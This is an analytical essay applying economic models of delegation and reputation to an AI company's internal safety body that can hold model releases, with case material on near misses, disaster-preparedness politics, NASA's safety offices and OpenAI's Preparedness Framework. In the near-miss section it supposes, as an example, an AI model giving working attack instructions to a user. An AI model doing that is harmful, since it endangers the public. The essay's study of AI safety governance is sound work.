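
A simple annual quota would work less well. Suppose the body gets two holds for every ten releases and loses any it hasn't used by the end of the year. In about 74% of years, fewer than two models are dangerous, so the body uses at least one leftover hold on a safe model. In another 7% of years, three or more are dangerous, and at least one is released without a hold. Letting unused holds carry over and earn interest gives the body a reason to save them.

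In a *Yale Law Journal* essay on what he calls bounded institutions, Listokin explains when a fixed limit suits a biased agent. His example is the US National Science Foundation. If Congress thinks the foundation is too keen on funding science, and the quality of proposals is fairly predictable from year to year, Congress should set a fixed budget. If the foundation would fund exactly the projects Congress wants, Congress should let it fund all of them.

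The number of dangerous AI models is probably much harder to predict than the quality of research proposals. A company releases few models, and each may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. A limit based on past releases could therefore be too low just when the risks change.

### When several dangerous models arrive in succession

If the body starts with a balance of 2 and the next three models are all dangerous, its balance falls to 1.11 after the first hold, 0.12 after the second, and −0.97 after the third. Leadership allows no holds for about the next six releases, although the body has judged every model correctly.

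If dangerous models arrive independently, the chance of three in a row is one in a thousand. But successive models often share training data, methods and flaws. If the chance that a model is dangerous rises to 70% whenever the previous one was dangerous, the chance of three in a row is 4.9%, or 49 times as high. After three dangerous models, the fourth would also have a 70% chance of being dangerous, and the body couldn't stop it.

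Leadership wouldn't want this outcome either. With these payoffs, it would rather let the body hold every model than none once the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds one in three. If leadership knew that dangerous models came in runs, it should relax the limit after a justified hold. But the body could then hold a safe model to get the limit relaxed. Leadership can't tell a body facing a run of dangerous models from one that has started to exaggerate.

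Having a second team repeat the tests, as suggested earlier, would help to tell them apart, and Malenko's audits suggest when to do it. The body could use its account for short delays and send each request for a long hold to the second team. If the second team confirmed the danger, the company would hold the model without reducing the body's balance. A series of dangerous models would then require several audits, but the body would keep its authority.

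This works only if the second team can judge the model and has no stake in releasing it. In Malenko's model, headquarters gains from discovering the truth because it wants to fund exactly the projects that deserve funding. An AI company's leadership may have a launch date to meet, and a team that reports to it may feel pressure to find the model safe. If the company also punished the body for making a false claim, a mistaken or biased audit would leave the body worse off than no audit.

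The strict regime also means something different here. In Lipnowski and Ramos's model, a transition towards conservatism means that the firm takes on fewer doubtful projects. If the projects are holds, it means fewer holds, so the company releases more of its dangerous models. This is closer to Martellini and Menzio's takeover, after which the principal hires everyone who applies.

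## What a principal infers about an agent it does not know

So far the principal has always known what the agent wants, and only the facts of each case were private. An AI company's leadership may not know its safety body that well, and may suspect that the body would object to anything or that its tests are unreliable. Each verdict then gives leadership evidence about the body as well as about the AI model.

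### Reputation and promised power

A body's reputation is the probability leadership assigns to each type the body might be. Suppose there are two types. An over-cautious body always says "hold." A sound body wants exactly what leadership wants and says "hold" only when a model is dangerous, which is half the time. Leadership initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the body is over-cautious.

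An over-cautious body always holds, so the chance that it is over-cautious and holds is 0.3. The chance that it is sound and holds is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. After one hold, leadership therefore puts the probability of over-caution at 0.3/0.65, or 46%. A second hold raises it to 63%. The table compares these probabilities with the balance of promised power in Li, Matouschek and Powell's model, for an agent who starts at 1.25 and makes only unfavourable choices.

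| Holds in a row | Probability that the body is over-cautious | Balance of promised power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.250 |
| 1 | 46% | 1.222 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.191 |
| 3 | 77% | 1.157 |

The body's balance falls because of the terms that leadership set. Its reputation also falls, but because leadership learns something about the body, which can happen even if leadership promised nothing.

Reputation and the balance also recover differently. An over-cautious body never clears a model, so a single clearance proves that the body is sound, while one favourable choice raises the balance only from 1.25 to 1.278. Reputation would also be restored at once if leadership became convinced that the body had been honest all along. Li and colleagues' principal is already convinced that her agent is honest, but she lowers his balance anyway.

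The effect of a staff change depends on who is replaced. A new chief executive can read the old verdicts and draw the same conclusions, but may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. A new head of safety might inherit the promise, but the old verdicts are poor evidence about someone who didn't reach them.

Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) make the same distinction in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*. In Li and colleagues' model, the agent's private information is new in every period. Deb, Mitchell and Pai's agent has such information too, but also has a lasting type that the principal doesn't know.

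### Credibility that an adviser can spend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a principal who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. He can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate, valuable information. An enemy can also build credibility this way, and at some point he gains more by deceiving her than by keeping her trust.

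A small calculation, with numbers that aren't Sobel's, shows when an enemy would stay honest for a while. Suppose he gains 1 by lying about an ordinary decision and 10 by lying about a major one, and one decision in ten is major. He loses 0.2 with each honest report, because it helps somebody he wants to harm. Once he has lied, nobody believes him again. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an enemy facing an ordinary decision waits for a major one, because waiting is worth about 3.7 to him and lying immediately is worth 1.

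An enemy who waits for an important decision before lying behaves exactly like a friend until then, so an agent's accurate reports on ordinary decisions are no evidence of which he is. If the principal began with a 30% suspicion that the agent was an enemy, she should still have it after a hundred such reports. Her trust should grow only if an enemy would sometimes have lied about decisions of that size. If an enemy would have lied about one in five, five accurate reports reduce her suspicion from 30% to 12%.

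For a safety body, the enemy to worry about is one that secretly wants models released. It could hold back several minor models, which would do the company little harm, and then approve the flagship. Leadership and outsiders would learn more from one verdict on a model the company badly wanted to release than from many verdicts on minor ones.

### How a good adviser becomes useless

In Sobel's model, concern for reputation makes an enemy behave well for a time. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that it can also lead a friend to give misleading advice. The adviser in his model has the same preferences as the decision-maker and would ordinarily tell the truth. But if the decision-maker thinks the adviser might be biased towards one decision, an honest recommendation of that decision looks suspicious. The adviser may then recommend the opposite so that the decision-maker will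 believe her next time. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, extend the problem to a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants the right repair as much as the customer does, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs he did, but not which ones the cars needed. A good mechanic who has happened to replace many engines lately therefore has a reason to do a tune-up on a car that needs an engine, to avoid looking like a bad one.

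The over-cautious safety body corresponds to the bad mechanic, and a hold corresponds to a new engine. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 3 to both leadership and a sound body, and a wrong one is worth −7 to both, compared with leadership deciding alone. A sound body that reports honestly is worth 3 per release. An over-cautious body is right half the time, so its average value to leadership is −2 per release. If leadership considers only the current release, it will therefore stop consulting the body once it thinks the body is more than 60% likely to be over-cautious.

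Suppose a sound body has held one model and finds that the next is dangerous as well. If it holds again, leadership's suspicion rises to 63% and leadership never consults it again, so the body gets 3 today and nothing afterwards. If it clears the dangerous model, it loses 7 today but proves that it isn't over-cautious, so leadership will consult it at every later release. At δ = 0.9 those releases are worth 27 to the body, which makes clearing worth 20 in total. The body therefore clears the model, as it would at any δ above about 0.77.

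Leadership can also work out that after one hold, a sound body will clear whatever comes next and so be right only half the time. Consulting either type then brings leadership an average loss of 2, so it has no reason to consult the body after one hold, whatever it believes about the body's type. The body therefore loses its influence at the first hold, so a sound body will clear the first model too. As a result, leadership never consults the body. It gives up an average of 1.5 a release, although there was a 70% chance that the body was sound and the two agreed about everything.

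A better starting reputation doesn't prevent this. If leadership began with a 1% suspicion, eight honest holds in a row would raise it past 60%, and the same reasoning would work backwards from the eighth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes the mechanic's version. If customers would desert him after 100 new engines, he won't replace the hundredth, so they desert him after 99, and then after 98.

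This argument assumes that leadership always consults a body it knows to be sound. Without that assumption, leadership may sometimes consult the body, but Ely and Välimäki show that a sound body's gain still shrinks towards zero as it becomes more patient. Patience was essential for cooperation in Li and colleagues' model, but here a more patient body is more willing to misreport to keep its future influence.

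When a sound body misreports, it always does so in the direction opposite to its suspected bias. When leadership suspects over-caution, the body clears dangerous models. If leadership or the public suspected instead that it would approve anything, it would have the same reason to hold a safe model. This incentive is separate from the rewards for agreement discussed earlier, because leadership here wants only the truth.

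### When the problem arises

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies which features of the mechanic's situation matter. Customers must be free to stay away, and must learn nothing more about him when they do. Anything he does that makes them want to come must sometimes look like the work of a bad mechanic, and he must be able to make that bad sign less likely by doing something else.

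These conditions seem to fit a safety body whose advice is optional. Honest work will sometimes lead such a body to recommend several holds in a row. Leadership can stop asking for its advice, and the body then can't improve its record.

Ely and colleagues also consider advisers who are honest even when it reduces their influence, and so would never clear a dangerous model to save their position. In the example, leadership would consult the body regardless of everything else if it thought there was at least a 40% chance that the body was this honest type. A small chance helps much less. When committed honesty and over-caution are both unlikely, the honest type must be far more likely than the over-cautious one for the problem to go away.

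A mechanic can also escape by giving each customer money, but only if everybody can see the gift and it is large enough to bring customers in by itself. Bad mechanics never do this, so a good one can show that he is good without botching a repair. A safety body would need an equally visible, harmless act that an over-cautious body would refuse to perform, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

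### Acting on bad ideas to stay employed

Leadership may also worry that its safety body is incompetent. Deb, Mitchell and Pai model an agent who may be good or bad. In each period the principal decides whether to pay to keep him on. A good agent sometimes has a good idea, which always succeeds, and sometimes a risky one, which usually fails. A bad agent has only bad ideas, which never succeed. Only the agent knows what kind of idea he has, but if he acts on it, everyone sees whether it succeeds. Acting costs him nothing, and he wants only to be kept on.

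In a working-paper version of *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell (2020) give the example of a scientist at a drug company. Even if he is talented, he may recommend an expensive trial of a compound that will probably fail, to show that he has ideas.

Suppose the company is 90% sure that its scientist is good. In each period, a good scientist has a good idea with probability 0.2 and a risky one with probability 0.3, and one risky idea in ten succeeds. A success is worth 1 to the company, a failure costs it 2, and employing him costs 0.05 a period. These numbers are illustrative, but the formulas are from the model. At δ = 0.9, if the company knew the scientist was good and he tried only good ideas, he would be worth 1.5 to it in total.

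If the company gives the scientist one period to prove himself, and he runs a trial only when he has a good idea, the company can expect to gain 0.37. But a scientist with a risky idea knows that he will lose his job if he does nothing, while a trial has a 10% chance of saving it, so he runs the trial. Failed trials turn the company's expected gain into a loss of about 0.05, so it does better not to employ him on these terms.

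A longer trial period doesn't solve this if an agent who proves himself good, however late, can always expect some further employment. Under that assumption, Deb and colleagues prove that whenever the principal employs the agent at all, there is some point at which the agent must succeed or be dismissed, and at that point a good agent acts on any risky idea. A bad agent sometimes acts too, because if only good agents acted, acting would prove that an agent was good, and every bad agent would do it.

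In some cases the principal can employ the agent profitably only if he sometimes holds back from risky ideas. Deb and colleagues show that, under the same assumption, she never employs him in these cases if she has any doubt about him. In the example, the company still loses about 0.05 when it is 99% sure of the scientist. His value to the company falls from 1.5 to zero as soon as it has any doubt about him, unless it is prepared to part with a scientist who has just proved himself.

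Bonuses don't change this result. A bonus for success makes a risky trial more attractive to the agent, and the principal won't keep a promise to pay him after a failure, since she means to dismiss him then anyway. Making the agent reimburse her for failures would work, but few experts could afford to cover the cost of a failed drug trial.

Making the agent easy to replace does not help either. Deb and colleagues consider a voter who can freely replace one politician with another of the same average quality. Keeping the incumbent means giving up the chance of finding someone better, which has the same effect as a cost of employing him. Suppose a politician who has proved himself always has some chance of staying on. Then no politician ever enacts a policy in the outcome that is best for the voter among those in which all politicians behave alike. In the earlier dismissal example, by contrast,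 the principal knew the agent's preferences, and being able to replace him solved her problem.

For a safety team, acting on an idea could mean raising an alarm. A team that has to justify its budget might report an ambiguous test result as a serious danger, hoping that further work will confirm it. A sound team therefore tends to raise too many alarms when leadership suspects it of incompetence, and too few when leadership suspects it of over-caution. The comparison works only for alarms that somebody later confirms or refutes, and leadership may never find out whether a hold was necessary.

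### Longer horizons

Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run objectives. Leadership therefore has to be patient as well as the safety body, because when only the safety body is patient, its patience leads it to clear dangerous models.

The 60% cutoff applies to a leadership that considers only the current release, like a motorist who visits the garage once. A leadership that expects to be there for later releases has a reason to consult a body it distrusts, because one clearance would show that the body is sound and worth consulting from then on. Suppose leadership's δ is also 0.9, which extends the example and isn't a result from any of the papers. It is then worth consulting the body until it has held five models in a row. After four holds, leadership is 87% sure that the body is over-cautious, in which case it would lose another 2 by consulting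 it again. But a sound body would now clear the fifth model whether or not it was safe, and would be worth 25 in total from that release onwards. The small chance that the body is sound is just enough to make a fifth consultation worthwhile.

A sound body therefore reports honestly until it has held four models in a row, which happens to only one sound body in sixteen. Leadership's expected gain per release rises from nothing to the equivalent of 1.8.

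The principal in Deb and colleagues' model also benefits from being more patient, though at first only because she tolerates more failures. If the drug company's δ rises from 0.90 to 0.92, it employs the scientist and accepts that he will run risky trials. Deb and colleagues report that a very patient principal can do even better.

The models therefore support this remedy for leadership but not for the safety body alone. A chief executive who expects to leave soon, or a company that may not survive to its next release, is in much the same position as the motorist.

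### Published reasons and outside review

If the body explained each hold, leadership and outsiders could judge it on more than its verdicts. Ely and colleagues show that the problem disappears if customers can see what the mechanic would do with a car in either condition. A body would come close to this if it published its criteria and full test results, so that anyone could check one against the other. Ordinary published reasons fall well short, because an over-cautious body can also write a persuasive memo. The case for written reasons is plausible, but none of these models includes them.

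In theory, good but imperfect evidence doesn't remove the problem. Ely and colleagues find that the market still breaks down when later customers can see whether each repaired car runs. The mechanic's diagnosis is occasionally wrong, so a car that runs isn't proof of an honest repair.

The same analysis applies to third-party review. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of holds on dangerous models and mistakenly confirms 10% of holds on safe ones. A confirmed hold then raises leadership's suspicion that the body is over-cautious from 30% to only 32%, because a sound body is nearly as likely to produce one. It would take twelve confirmed holds in a row to raise that suspicion past 60%, compared with two holds without a reviewer.

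The reasoning still works backwards from the twelfth hold in principle, but it would require leadership and the body to expect each other to think twelve steps ahead, so a real body might well stay honest. The reviewer's mistakes are a bigger danger. The reviewer fails to confirm one in ten of a sound body's justified holds, and a failure to confirm raises leadership's suspicion from 30% to 81%.

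The reviewer could also check the models that the body clears. Suppose the reviewer never raises a false alarm, and leadership stops consulting any body caught clearing a dangerous model. At δ = 0.9, the reviewer would have to catch 63% of wrong clearances to keep a sound body from clearing a dangerous model to save its reputation. At δ = 0.99, it would have to catch 97%, because much more future influence is at stake. Leadership would also have to carry out the threat against a body that had just proved it wasn't over-cautious.

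The formal models support outside review only if the reviewer is almost never wrong. A reviewer who is wrong more often probably still helps, but that is a judgement about how real people reason.

Leadership could instead agree to forget old holds. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines this for the mechanic, whose customers now see only recent periods. If they remember many periods, the market still fails, partly because a gap in his work makes later customers stay away. If they remember only a few, he has no reason to misbehave, but they never learn enough to change their decisions. No length in between gives them useful information without tempting him to do the wrong repair.

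### Protected terms of office

If leadership must consult the body for a fixed number of releases and then replace it whatever it has done, no verdict can lengthen or shorten the body's influence, so a sound body has no reason to report dishonestly. In the over-caution example, leadership gains 1.5 a release on average but has a 30% chance of spending the whole term with a body that holds every release. Leadership will want to end the term early if the first two verdicts are holds, so the guarantee of a fixed term has to bind it.

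Deb and colleagues find the same effect for the scientist once they drop the assumption that an agent who proves himself can always expect to stay on. If the company employs him for a fixed term whatever happens, he gains nothing by running a risky trial. In the earlier example, the company could offer a term of up to fifteen periods before a scientist with no successes stopped being worth his cost, and a term of that length would be worth about 1.03 to the company. His incentive to avoid risky trials is weak, though, because he is merely indifferent to running them. A scientist who wanted a success on his CV would have a reason to run them.

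The company must also let him go at the end of the term even if he has proved himself, because a chance of staying on would bring back the temptation. Deb and colleagues use this argument to defend term limits for politicians. In their model, term limits work because they force good politicians out of office, which is the effect critics object to.

A more flexible arrangement gives the agent two periods to succeed. If he does, he gets what the 2020 version calls tenure. A failure in the first period ends his employment, so he runs only good projects then. In the second period he also tries risky ones. If he has no success in either period, he gets one final "grace period", after which he leaves even if he succeeds in it. In the example this arrangement is worth 0.40 to the company, less than the fixed term. It does better than the fixed term when both sides are very patient, because tenure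 lasts, while the principal can't credibly offer an unproven agent an unlimited term. As the two sides become more patient, a fixed term makes up a smaller part of the future they care about.

Weaker forms of protection may also help. Deb and colleagues suggest that where failures are very costly, a firm may do better with in-house researchers than with consultants, whose short contracts give them more reason to prove themselves quickly. They also show that a customer who pays in advance for several periods can get better work than one who decides each time whether to return, because the provider doesn't have to prove itself to get each visit.

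Of these remedies, protected terms have the clearest support from a model, provided that the term isn't renewable and guarantees consultation as well as employment. If leadership can renew the term, the body again has to think about how its verdicts look as the renewal date approaches. And if the guarantee covers only salaries, leadership can keep paying the body but stop consulting it.

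## Why a safety body's record is hard to judge

An AI company's leadership can judge its safety body by what happened after the body's verdicts. Those results should be better evidence than the verdicts themselves, but leadership usually sees results only for the models the body cleared.

### The models nobody releases

When a safety body holds back a model, leadership can't tell from the outcome whether the model would have caused a disaster or been harmless, because a held model causes no harm either way. Leadership does see the delay and lost sales from each hold, so it collects a list of losses with no visible benefits to set against them.

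Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing a serious incident if the company releases it. A competent safety body holds eight in ten of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones. That is eight models in every hundred. A careless body also holds eight in every hundred but picks them at random, so leadership can't tell the two bodies apart by counting holds. The competent body clears 92 models, of which two are dangerous, so about 1% of the models it clears cause an incident. One in ten of the models the careless body clears is dangerous, so 5% of the models it clears cause an incident.

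Leadership starts out believing that its safety body is equally likely to be competent or careless. A release has a 99% chance of avoiding a serious incident if the body is competent and a 95% chance if it is careless. Each release without a serious incident therefore multiplies the odds that the body is competent by 99/95, or about 1.04.

| What leadership sees | Probability that the body is competent |
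|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| 10 quiet releases | 60% |
| 39 quiet releases | 83% |
| 54 quiet releases | 90% |
| 1 incident | 17% |
| 10 quiet releases and 1 incident | 23% |
| 39 quiet releases and 1 incident | 50% |

Ten releases without an incident are weak evidence that a safety body is careful, because a careless one has a 60% chance of the same record. A careless body is five times as likely as a careful one to have an incident on any given release, so it takes about 39 incident-free releases to offset the evidence from a single incident. At four major releases a year, that is almost ten years.

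Leadership is right to react more strongly to one incident than to several years without one. But even a competent body has about a 10% chance of at least one incident in its first ten releases. If that happens, leadership will have good reason to distrust a body that did its job well.

Leadership could judge the body's competence much faster if it knew which held models would have caused an incident. Half of the competent body's held models would have, compared with 5% of the careless body's. Learning that one held model would have caused an incident would raise leadership's belief that the body is competent from 50% to 91%. But leadership can't learn this without releasing the model and risking the harm.

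The record also depends on how many of the models are dangerous. If that share doubles to two in ten, the competent body's incident rate rises from about 1% to 2.4%, even though it still catches eight in ten dangerous models. A leadership that didn't know the share had risen would conclude that the body had become worse.

### Getting more evidence from each model

Near misses could help people judge a safety body's record because they are probably more common than disasters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. For example, an AI model might give working instructions for an attack to a user who happens to be a researcher and reports the problem.

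Suppose that careful and careless bodies both have four near misses for every serious incident. Ten releases with no near misses or incidents would raise leadership's belief that the body is careful from 50% to 91%, compared with 60% if leadership tracked only incidents. One near miss should lower that belief from 50% to 17%, as an incident would, because both are five times as likely under a careless body. If leadership mistakenly counts the near miss as a quiet release, its belief rises to 51%.

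The company could also keep the models it holds and test them again once it has better tests. Suppose the later test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It would then flag 90% of the competent body's held models but only 18% of the careless body's, most of which are safe. One confirmed hold would raise leadership's belief from 50% to 83%, as much as 39 quiet releases would. (Confirmed holds revealed much less in the earlier example of the over-cautious body, because half of all models there were dangerous and even a body that held everything was often right.)

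Retesting a model with the same flawed method will repeat the first test's mistakes, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for tests on a model it doesn't plan to sell.

In a staged release, the company gives a model to a small group of users before everyone else. This can produce some evidence about a model the company would otherwise hold back, but the amount depends on how common the harm is. Suppose incidents occur in proportion to use and the first group is 2% of the eventual users. A dangerous model with a 50% chance of an incident over the full release has only a 1.4% chance of one in the first stage. If leadership thought the model was 10% likely to be dangerous, a first stage without incidents would lower that estimate only to 9.9%.

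Staged releases reveal common faults well, but they are poor at revealing rare disasters unless the company watches the first users closely enough to notice near misses. If those first users are all trusted customers, the company will also learn little about what a criminal would do with the model.

### Near misses that people count as successes

People often count near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the one who failed. Leadership may therefore not hold it against a safety body when a project it cleared avoided failure only by luck.

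In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to choose the riskier option, so the extra information seems to have made them feel safer when it should have made them wary.

Tinsley and colleagues later found the same pattern in decisions about hurricanes and oil rigs. They also found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, but become more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. A company could encourage caution by focusing its near-miss reports on what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

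Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes an analysis of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, and leaders may have stressed safety when staff were already more alert.

None of this follow-up work is an independent replication, because the research teams overlap. Tinsley disclosed in a later article that NASA and the National Science Foundation funded part of the research. NASA had no obvious incentive to find that its own staff misjudge near misses, so the team overlap is the bigger concern.

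It can be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss. If a backup safeguard stopped the harm, the near miss is evidence that the safeguard works. Even if nobody knows why the harm didn't occur, a long run of harmless near misses suggests that the danger is smaller than it looked. But that evidence builds up slowly. A hundred harmless near misses in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a 3% chance that the next one will be a disaster.

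### What voters reward

Elected governments also must decide how much to spend on preventing harm that voters may never see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares each county with itself over time and allows for national swings, so a county's usual politics or flood risk should not distort the results.

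Voters rewarded disaster relief: raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. Healy and Malhotra found no significant reward for spending on preparedness, although they estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The $7 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the bottom of that range is more than the dollar spent.

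Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra argue that voters' behaviour helps explain the difference.

Leadership can't see the harm that a hold prevents, and voters may likewise ignore preparedness because they can't see the damage it prevents. Healy and Malhotra list this as one possible explanation for voters' behavior but don't test it directly. Their results at least partly support a different explanation, because voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and not when the government spent it on collective work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness that paid them directly.

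Some other explanations fit the evidence less well. Voters responded to relief from earlier in a presidential term about as much as to relief from the final year, so they weren't simply forgetting. They also ignored large preparedness projects as much as small ones, which suggests that low visibility wasn't the reason, although a project's size is only a rough measure of what voters notice.

Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in the journal *Political Behavior*, which links voters' opposition to preparedness spending with missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief. Lack of personal experience of disasters did not seem to be the cause. If leadership resembles these voters, a safety body might gain support by showing what a model it held back could do, without waiting for an incident.

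The attention a disaster draws to prevention may also fade. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. Healy and Malhotra report that by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two survey questions may not be strictly comparable, but the drop is large.

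### NASA's safety offices

NASA reorganised its safety work after each of three fatal accidents: the Apollo 1 fire in 1967 and the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what the first two reorganisations achieved.

After the Apollo fire, Congress required NASA to create separate safety offices, but much of their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, recommended a headquarters safety office that was independent of the programmes, had its own workforce and had direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office within months but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990 the General Accounting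 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this arrangement. NASA still hadn't changed it when Columbia was lost.

By then the Shuttle programme was in effect buying safety work from the people who were supposed to check it, and could buy only as much as its funding allowed. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters, and the Board concluded that he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

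Foam from the Shuttle's fuel tank had been hitting the spacecraft for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. On an October 2002 flight, a piece struck one of the booster rockets. Managers approved the next flight by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. That flight succeeded, and nobody discussed the October strike at the review for Columbia's final mission. Dillon and Tinsley saw something similar in their experiments, but in this case a later success made the near miss look even less important.

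When foam hit the space shuttle Columbia, engineers asked for images of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence most likely to show it. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the whole organisation for their silence, because the safety staff lacked the resources and analytical capability to challenge the programme.

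The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a new technical authority that would set engineering standards, have the sole power to waive them, and independently verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This power matters for judging a record because NASA's main problem database included only foam strikes that someone had classed as anomalies, which hid how common the strikes were.

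The Board wanted permanent changes because it didn't trust what it called "renewed post-accident vigilance" to keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

NASA responded by creating an "independent Technical Authority". The NASA Administrator gave authority over technical requirements to the chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to individual experts, called warrant holders, for particular systems or engineering disciplines. Headquarters paid for their work from a common pool. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had as much authority as a programme manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters. Programme managers kept control of cost and schedule.

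This arrangement lasted about a year. A new Administrator, Michael Griffin, then moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments, and NASA dropped the word "independent" from the authority's name. Under the rules he set out in early 2006, engineers outside the programme manager's chain of command set the requirements for safe operation. The programme manager certifies that the flight meets them, and the safety office certifies that the manager has complied.

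It isn't clear that the technical authority became weaker. The new system gave authority to people who also did technical work for the projects, which seems further from what the Board wanted. But it also gave them the backing of established departments, and programme managers still couldn't change the safety requirements. The documented change is in where the authority sat and how NASA organised it, and we can't tell from that whether engineers won fewer arguments afterwards.

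Some of the changes lasted. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA set up after Columbia, was still carrying out independent tests and assessments in fiscal 2025, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*. But Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that NASA's outside safety panel wants technical authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure and properly funded. The panel is worried about staff losses, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets.

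One accident can affect a safety body's standing, as it did with the same panel. In 1996 the panel had found that handing Shuttle operations to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. After the Columbia accident, as Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reported, the Board and Congress criticised the panel and all nine members resigned, whatever advice each had given.

### Success and complacency

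The Columbia Board concluded that NASA had relied on past success as a substitute for sound engineering. NASA's history only partly supports the broader lesson people often draw from this, that success makes organisations complacent and that complacency then causes safety bodies to lose their authority.

NASA never gave its headquarters safety office the direct authority that the Rogers Commission recommended, so the office could not have lost it. NASA did reduce checking when it handed Shuttle operations to a single contractor in the mid-1990s. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half and lost much of its own safety expertise. These cuts are well documented, but their cause is harder to establish.

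An agency may remove inspections because it is short of money rather than because it is complacent. In PBS's *Columbia Report Background*, John Logsdon, a member of the Board, says that NASA cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% each during the 1990s to pay for other programmes. A manager facing cuts that large might remove inspections even while worrying about safety. Both explanations can also be true, since a long run of successful flights makes cuts easier to defend.

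There is better evidence that past success affected particular decisions. In 1999, an independent team found that the Shuttle programme was using earlier successes to justify accepting more risk. The Columbia Board found hazard reports in which a danger was accepted because of experience on previous flights. Both findings show managers giving too much weight to successful flights, but neither shows that success caused the safety offices to lose authority.

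The Shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew, which justified some confidence. Someone who began with even odds between a 1% and a 5% chance of losing the Shuttle on each flight would have been 97% sure of the lower figure after those 87 missions. But many of those flights came before the inspection cuts, so they were weaker evidence about later flights. An AI company would make the same mistake if it reduced its safety body's testing after thirty releases without incident and expected the next thirty to go equally well.

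Success doesn't always weaken safety organisations. The Board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy keeps technical authority, and the funding for it, separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, similar to the protected terms discussed earlier. Since 1996, the programme had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident.

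The Board chose the Navy programme partly because of its good record, so the comparison can't show that the programme's structure produced that record. Other organisations may have had the same structure and still suffered accidents.

The Board's other comparison at least gives failure rates for both groups. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, independently checks launches for the US Air Force. The Board gives a failure rate of 2.9% for the rockets Aerospace checks, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, and credits the checks with significantly reducing engineering errors. But the two groups may also have differed in the age of their designs or in how much their owners spent on each launch, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

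## Safety bodies inside AI companies across model releases

The Columbia Board could establish who at NASA had the power to stop a flight, but outsiders studying AI companies mostly have to rely on press reports and what the companies publish about themselves. OpenAI is a useful case because in 2026 it paused training twice, released its most capable model with restrictions, and then shelved that model's successor. The company's safety bodies may have forced these decisions, or leadership may have wanted them anyway, in which case they are not evidence of anyone else's authority.

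### Who can recommend and who can refuse

In December 2023 OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy that limits the development or release of a model according to its risks. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the framework also set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

In the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the SAG recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. The SAG is a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions.

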